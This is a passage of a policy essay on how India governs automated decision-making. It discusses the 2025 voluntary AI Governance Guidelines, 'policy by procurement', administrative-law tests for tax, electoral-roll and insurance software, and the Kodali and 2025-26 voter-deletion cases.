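The government has since chosen voluntary measures more openly. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to draft the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government released that November. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on data protection, consumer rights, crime and information technology could deal with many of the risks. It took its seven principles from a committee of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, rather than from NITI Aayog. One of them is "Innovation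 over Restraint", under which officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when all else is equal.

The committee recommended industry codes, technical standards and self-certification, and said these carry no legal force or punishment. To create some pressure, it listed six mechanisms: transparency reports, internal policies, self-certification, monitoring by competitors and civil society, hearings before regulators or parliamentary committees, and software with legal requirements built into it. Mohanty had listed the same six. He had also suggested using government contracts, but the committee did not include these in its examples of incentives, which were access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), public recognition, technical help and venture capital.

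Two articles in Tech Policy Press, an American outlet, criticised India's new AI governance guidelines on grounds close to Joshi's. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* concluded that the guidelines "bet on self-regulation". *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* called them "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions".

The second criticism is slightly unfair, because the *India AI Governance Guidelines* propose measures that would be real steps towards recourse if the government adopted them. The Guidelines recommend mandatory complaint channels that are easy to find and available in several languages. They also propose that a firm's liability should depend on its role, the level of risk and the care it took. They say that internet platforms' legal immunity for content posted by others is unlikely to cover many systems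 that generate content themselves, and they call for the Information Technology Act to be amended to settle the matter.

Other passages point the opposite way. The committee noted the central bank committee's call for a "tolerant" attitude to a firm's first or one-off failures, though it added that the rule of law is paramount. But a bank's one-off failure may affect the only loan application a customer makes that year. The committee also wanted a national database of AI incidents to which firms could report without fear of penalties. This protection should bring in more reports, as it does in aviation, but the database would not compensate anyone, so the committee was right to keep it separate from complaints.

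In December 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". It is hard to see how they could prevent it, because the same statement calls them "principle-based and not prescriptive" and leaves enforcement to sector regulators acting within their existing powers. The guidelines also recommend that India develop a way to classify AI by risk, so India had not yet decided which systems count as high-risk.

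The government's stated position had not changed by February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau wrote in another document that the approach "balances innovation with safeguards". However, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* do allow for an AI law. The committee said that regulators might later make some voluntary measures compulsory, and it listed drafting new laws in response to "emerging risks and capabilities" among its long-term priorities. NITI Aayog had proposed much the same order in 2021, with voluntary measures first and legislation as high-risk uses matured.

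## What would make the state answerable for automated decisions?

Joshi's criticism of self-regulation is mostly about firms, but much of the software he studies makes or shapes decisions for the Indian state. Someone who loses a pension because of such software can't take an official to court for ignoring NITI Aayog's ethics principles, and government purchasing rules exist mainly to protect public money. Joshi thinks administrative law, which already governs how public authorities make decisions, could provide much of the missing accountability if judges applied it to software.

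### Policy by procurement

Joshi argues that private firms end up making public policy when they design software for the government. He calls this "policy by procurement", an idea he takes from the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger. As he describes it in *AI governance in India*, it happens roughly like this:

1. An agency decides to automate a task, hoping to cut costs, reduce corruption and get neutral decisions.
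2. It buys the software from a private firm, as Indian governments have done with many functions since they liberalised the economy.
3. Someone has to turn the policy into data and code. This means choosing which records count as "ground truth", how to model them and which outcome to optimise.
4. The firm makes many of these choices, often with little input from officials, who may not understand how the system works.
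5. The agency applies the results to people, who have few legal means of challenging the choices inside the software.

Suppose a state wants to stop paying a welfare pension to anyone who owns a car. The firm that builds the software has to decide whether to believe the vehicle register or the applicant, and how closely two names must match. It also has to weigh the risk of paying a car owner against the risk of refusing someone who has no car. If it accepts loose matches, people will lose pensions because their names are similar to a car owner's. An official who published that matching rule would have to defend it, but in software it may look like a technical setting.

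Purchasing rules don't help this pensioner, because they are meant to make spending transparent and efficient. Joshi notes one partial exception, Tamil Nadu's 2020 guidelines on safe and ethical AI, which encourage the state's departments to evaluate the ethics of AI systems they buy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), for which Joshi led the research, lists Tamil Nadu's policy among procurement conditions. Such conditions can make a firm liable under its contract if its system isn't transparent or fair. This gives the government some power over the firm, but the pensioner has no contract with the firm.

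Joshi's article doesn't examine any Indian contract or show a particular firm making a policy choice. The problem also doesn't depend on outsourcing, because the pensioner would be no better off if civil servants wrote the same matching rule themselves and kept it secret.

### The AI Observatory

Joshi had already collected Indian examples in the AI Observatory, which he launched in December 2020. The Mozilla Foundation said the catalogue included predictive policing in Delhi, smart city systems in Bengaluru and welfare algorithms in Telangana. Joshi grouped the harms under headings such as surveillance and profiling, dispossession, and discrimination. His case studies covered police use of facial recognition without legal authority, and Samagra Vedika, a system that excluded people from welfare they badly needed. Another covered opaque decisions about who could travel, made using the government's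 contact-tracing app, Aarogya Setu.

Joshi wanted transparency and accountability written into law. Transparency would let citizens and independent watchdogs find out whether a system was going wrong, and accountability would make agencies and companies answer for the harm. Without a legal right of access, outsiders may struggle to investigate. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit software used in Indian welfare but couldn't finish because it had trouble getting access.

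### Three systems and the legal tests

In his 2022 chapter, Joshi asks how existing law would apply to three systems. He documents these facts about them:

- **Income tax:** In 2019 the government introduced "faceless" assessment to replace manual scrutiny of tax returns, and in 2020 Parliament wrote two automated tools into the Income Tax Act. One allocates cases at random, and the other examines officials' draft assessments "with a view to reduce the scope of discretion". The government has not published the algorithms, and neither the Act nor the tax board's rules specify what they must consider.
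- **Electoral rolls:** In 2015 the Election Commission began linking the rolls to the Aadhaar identity system and used software to look for people registered more than once.
- **Public health insurance:** The government launched a scheme for poor households in 2018 and brought in private firms to look for fraud. According to the scheme's own documents, its software searches claims, images and clinical notes for suspicious patterns. A finding of apparent fraud can trigger an investigation, after which officials may reject the claim.

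Joshi draws several tests for software from the grounds on which Indian courts review official decisions: legal power, reasonableness and fair procedure.

Parliament can't give officials a power so vague that they could use it arbitrarily. Joshi suggests that the tax provisions might fail this test, because they authorise "suitable technological tools" without specifying the principles on which the tools should work. He is right to be cautious, because the judgment he cites on vagueness, *Shreya Singhal*, struck down a law restricting online speech, and a court might well tolerate more vagueness about how the tax office assigns its files.

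An official with discretion must also use it herself, rather than blindly follow someone else or a procedure that stops her from considering the individual case. Joshi says that software that made and carried out a decision alone would clearly break this rule. Usually an official approves the result, but people often accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Joshi infers that this happened with the electoral rolls, because officials removed too many names in too little time to have considered each one. That is plausible, though he doesn't show the calculation. The rule allows officials to delegate a decision when the law authorises it, so it is less useful against the tax tools, which Parliament approved.

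A decision is unreasonable if it depends on irrelevant facts or ignores relevant ones. Joshi imagines that the insurance software might use people's social media behaviour or shopping to look for fraud, or might learn to treat people with certain disabilities as more likely to commit it. The government hasn't disclosed what factors the software uses, so he can't say whether it does either of these things.

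The last two tests come from the principles of natural justice in Indian law. The rule against bias applies when a reasonable, informed person would think bias likely, so a claimant needn't prove that bias affected the result. Software that learns from past decisions could reproduce prejudices about caste or gender. The right to a fair hearing includes notice, access to the evidence and a chance to answer it. Taxpayers had already complained to several High Courts that the tax office finalised faceless assessments without giving them a personal hearing. Their complaint doesn't depend on how the algorithm worked, since officials can refuse a hearing without using an algorithm.

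Joshi admits that these tests have a serious weakness. The claimant normally has to show a real likelihood of bias, which is very hard if nobody outside the government may inspect the system. Officials also have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, and courts in other common law countries have provided little guidance. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin court allowed the use of a risk score because the judge had considered the score without relying on it. Joshi objects that the court never clearly explained the difference. (He describes it as a case about bail, but it concerned sentencing.)

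### What could a deleted voter do?

The electoral roll case best tests Joshi's argument because it reached court. Srinivas Kodali, a technology researcher in Hyderabad, filed a petition in 2018 alleging that the Election Commission's use of secret software had led to almost 2.7 million deletions in Telangana and 1.9 million in Andhra Pradesh, in violation of the legal procedure.

The number of voters deleted in Telangana is uncertain. Firstpost reported over 3 million, citing a reply to a right-to-information request. The Hindu reported that the state's roll fell from 28.2 million in 2014 to 26.0 million in 2016. That net fall of about 2.2 million probably understates the deletions, since new voters would have joined. Officials said many people had moved to Andhra Pradesh after the two states separated, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Plea in Hyderabad High Court questions fall in voter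 numbers* (2018). Kodali replied that one of the states should then have gained voters. The reported figures don't show how many deletions were wrong or whether officials checked the names first. In The News Minute's *EC deleted voter data in Telugu states based on a software algorithm*, Telangana's election office denied that officials in Andhra Pradesh had relied solely on the software.

Suppose a voter finds today that software has led to her removal from the electoral roll. Under NITI Aayog's accountability principle, the Election Commission should assess the system's risks, set up audits and give her somewhere to complain. The inclusivity principle would add an affordable way to contest the decision. These measures are roughly what she needs, but she couldn't insist on any of them, because NITI Aayog can't make binding rules and the Commission is an independent constitutional body. The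 advisory council that NITI Aayog proposed would have had no power to hear her complaint either.

Existing law gives the voter more protection. Before deleting names, an electoral officer must publish a list of them and say when and where he will consider the matter. If he thinks she has moved away or is ineligible, he must, as far as practicable, give her a reasonable chance to object. She can appeal to the District Magistrate and then to the state's Chief Electoral Officer. If the officer skipped these steps, or simply accepted the software's list, she could ask a High Court to set the deletion aside. The missing notice would be her best argument, because she could make it without knowing anything about the algorithm.

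Kodali went beyond seeking one voter's reinstatement. He asked the court to make the Commission release the source code and a log showing when it had deleted each voter, and to order a forensic audit of the software. The Commission answered that the software was "not a decision making system". It said the software listed people with similar details and left officers to follow the legal procedure.

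Chief Justice Sharma (2022), in *Srinivas Kodali, vs The Election Commission Of India*, refused all of these requests. He found no "documentary proof" of large-scale deletions, observed that the petition was four years old, and said that anyone wrongly removed could apply to rejoin the roll. Kodali therefore lost partly because he lacked evidence that the log might have contained. Reapplying can restore a person's vote for the next election, but it doesn't make up for the one she missed or explain why the Commission removed her.

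Joshi's chapter mentions the petition but not the ruling. The ruling is good evidence for his point about proof, but it also makes his conclusion look more optimistic. He concludes that a response would probably have to come from India's higher courts, because Indian administrative law is largely uncodified and rooted in the constitution, so judges are well placed to apply it to software.

Kodali appealed. According to The Leaflet's *Supreme Court issues notice in petition alleging arbitrary deletion*, he said that software in a similar exercise in 2015 had flagged 3,754,648 voters as duplicates, of whom field checks confirmed only 247,789. The petition gives this as 8%, but it is about 7%. If the figures are right, the software was very poor at finding duplicates. But they also suggest that officials checked its results in 2015, which fits the Commission's defence. The Supreme Court of India's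 *Srinivas Kodali versus The Election Commission of India* (2022) is a short order asking the other side to respond, and the court does not appear to have decided the appeal since.

### The voter revisions of 2025 and 2026

The Commission began a much larger check in June 2025, requiring voters to register again state by state. In Bihar the roll fell from 78.9 million names to 74.2 million. Officials there left anyone who didn't return a form off the draft roll, without first sending them a notice of deletion. In *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*, Chief Justice Kant (2026) upheld the exercise. He ruled that it preserved the safeguards of notice and hearing "in substance", because people could still claim a place before the roll became final.

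The judgment was about door-to-door registration, but it matters for Joshi's argument about fair hearings. It suggests that courts may accept a published draft and a later chance to object, even when the voter gets no individual warning at the start. Kant also wrote that officials need to follow due process and have "cogent material" to disturb an existing entry, so a software match alone might not be enough.

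In West Bengal, software did play a large part. It compared the family links that voters claimed with electoral rolls more than twenty years old, and flagged what the Commission called "logical discrepancies", such as more than six voters naming the same ancestor. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that the Commission had given officials no written instructions for resolving these cases. The limit of six is the kind of policy choice Joshi worries about, since it exposes large families to more suspicion. During the Bihar revision, the Commission had told the Supreme Court that its earlier software for finding duplicates varied in accuracy.

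Officials were supposed to consider each case before summoning anyone, but The Reporters' Collective later reported that they printed and signed the notices in bulk because the deadlines were impossible to meet. This is better evidence than Joshi had in 2022 that officials surrender their discretion, though a summons did not by itself remove anyone from the roll.

The courts responded more actively than in Kodali's case. The Supreme Court of India's January order, *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), put the number of voters flagged for discrepancies at about 13.6 million. The judges told officials to display the names in public places, allow ten more days for documents and objections, and hear the people affected. They later proposed that judicial officers from the state decide the pending cases, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC turns to Calcutta HC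 for adjudication of LD claims*. This is much closer to what Joshi hoped for, but the January order did not require the Commission to explain or publish its software. It therefore helped people answer the flags without giving outsiders a way to test them.

Going to court also takes time, which a voter may not have. *Supreme Court Rejects Plea Of Candidate Deleted From Electoral Roll* (Shrivastava, 2026) reported in April that a candidate in Tamil Nadu had lost such a case after the Commission objected that the challenge came too late.

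### Which accountability measures work?

The 2021 study examined laws and policies meant to prevent or correct such problems. The researchers collected more than forty examples from over twenty national and local governments, and interviewed officials and civil society groups in places such as Canada, France, New Zealand and New York City. They defined accountability as a relationship in which those who build, buy or use an algorithm must justify it to a body that can impose consequences. By that definition, NITI Aayog's principles don't provide accountability on their own.

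The study could not establish which measures work best. Most were only two or three years old, and the researchers said evidence of their effects was limited. They also acknowledged that they had concentrated on Europe and North America and lacked perspectives from the Global South, so their findings may not transfer well to India. What they could report was how governments were using eight kinds of measure:

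| Measure | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|
| Principles and guidelines | Agencies and sometimes the public can judge conduct against them, but they don't bind anyone. |
| Bans and moratoria | Governments have mostly applied them to police use of facial recognition. |
| Public transparency | Amsterdam and Helsinki publish registers of their algorithms. |
| Impact assessments | Agencies mostly assess themselves, often without publishing the results or properly involving the people affected. |
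| Audits and inspections | They show promise alongside other measures, but remain largely ad hoc. |
| Independent oversight | Some bodies have legal powers, while others only advise. |
| Hearings and appeals | They let people contest particular decisions. |
| Procurement conditions | A firm that breaks them can be liable under its contract. |

The researchers then identified six factors that help such policies succeed. The one closest to Joshi's critique is a binding legal framework with clear incentives for agencies to comply. The others are clear definitions, a suitable scope, transparency designed for its audience, public participation and coordination between agencies. Most governments had started with voluntary measures or executive orders, partly because legislation is slow and depends on political will. The researchers also found that bad publicity and a culture of public service gave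 officials reasons to act. The study supports Joshi's preference for law but doesn't show that voluntary measures are useless.

An opinion article in Deccan Herald criticises India's 2023 data protection law for lacking the European right not to be subject solely to automated decisions. Copying that right might do little for a voter deleted from the electoral roll, because the Election Commission says an officer makes the final decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership recommended that definitions cover any system that helps to make a decision, as well as those that replace the human decision-maker. A law written that way would apply to the Commission's software even if an officer checked every name.
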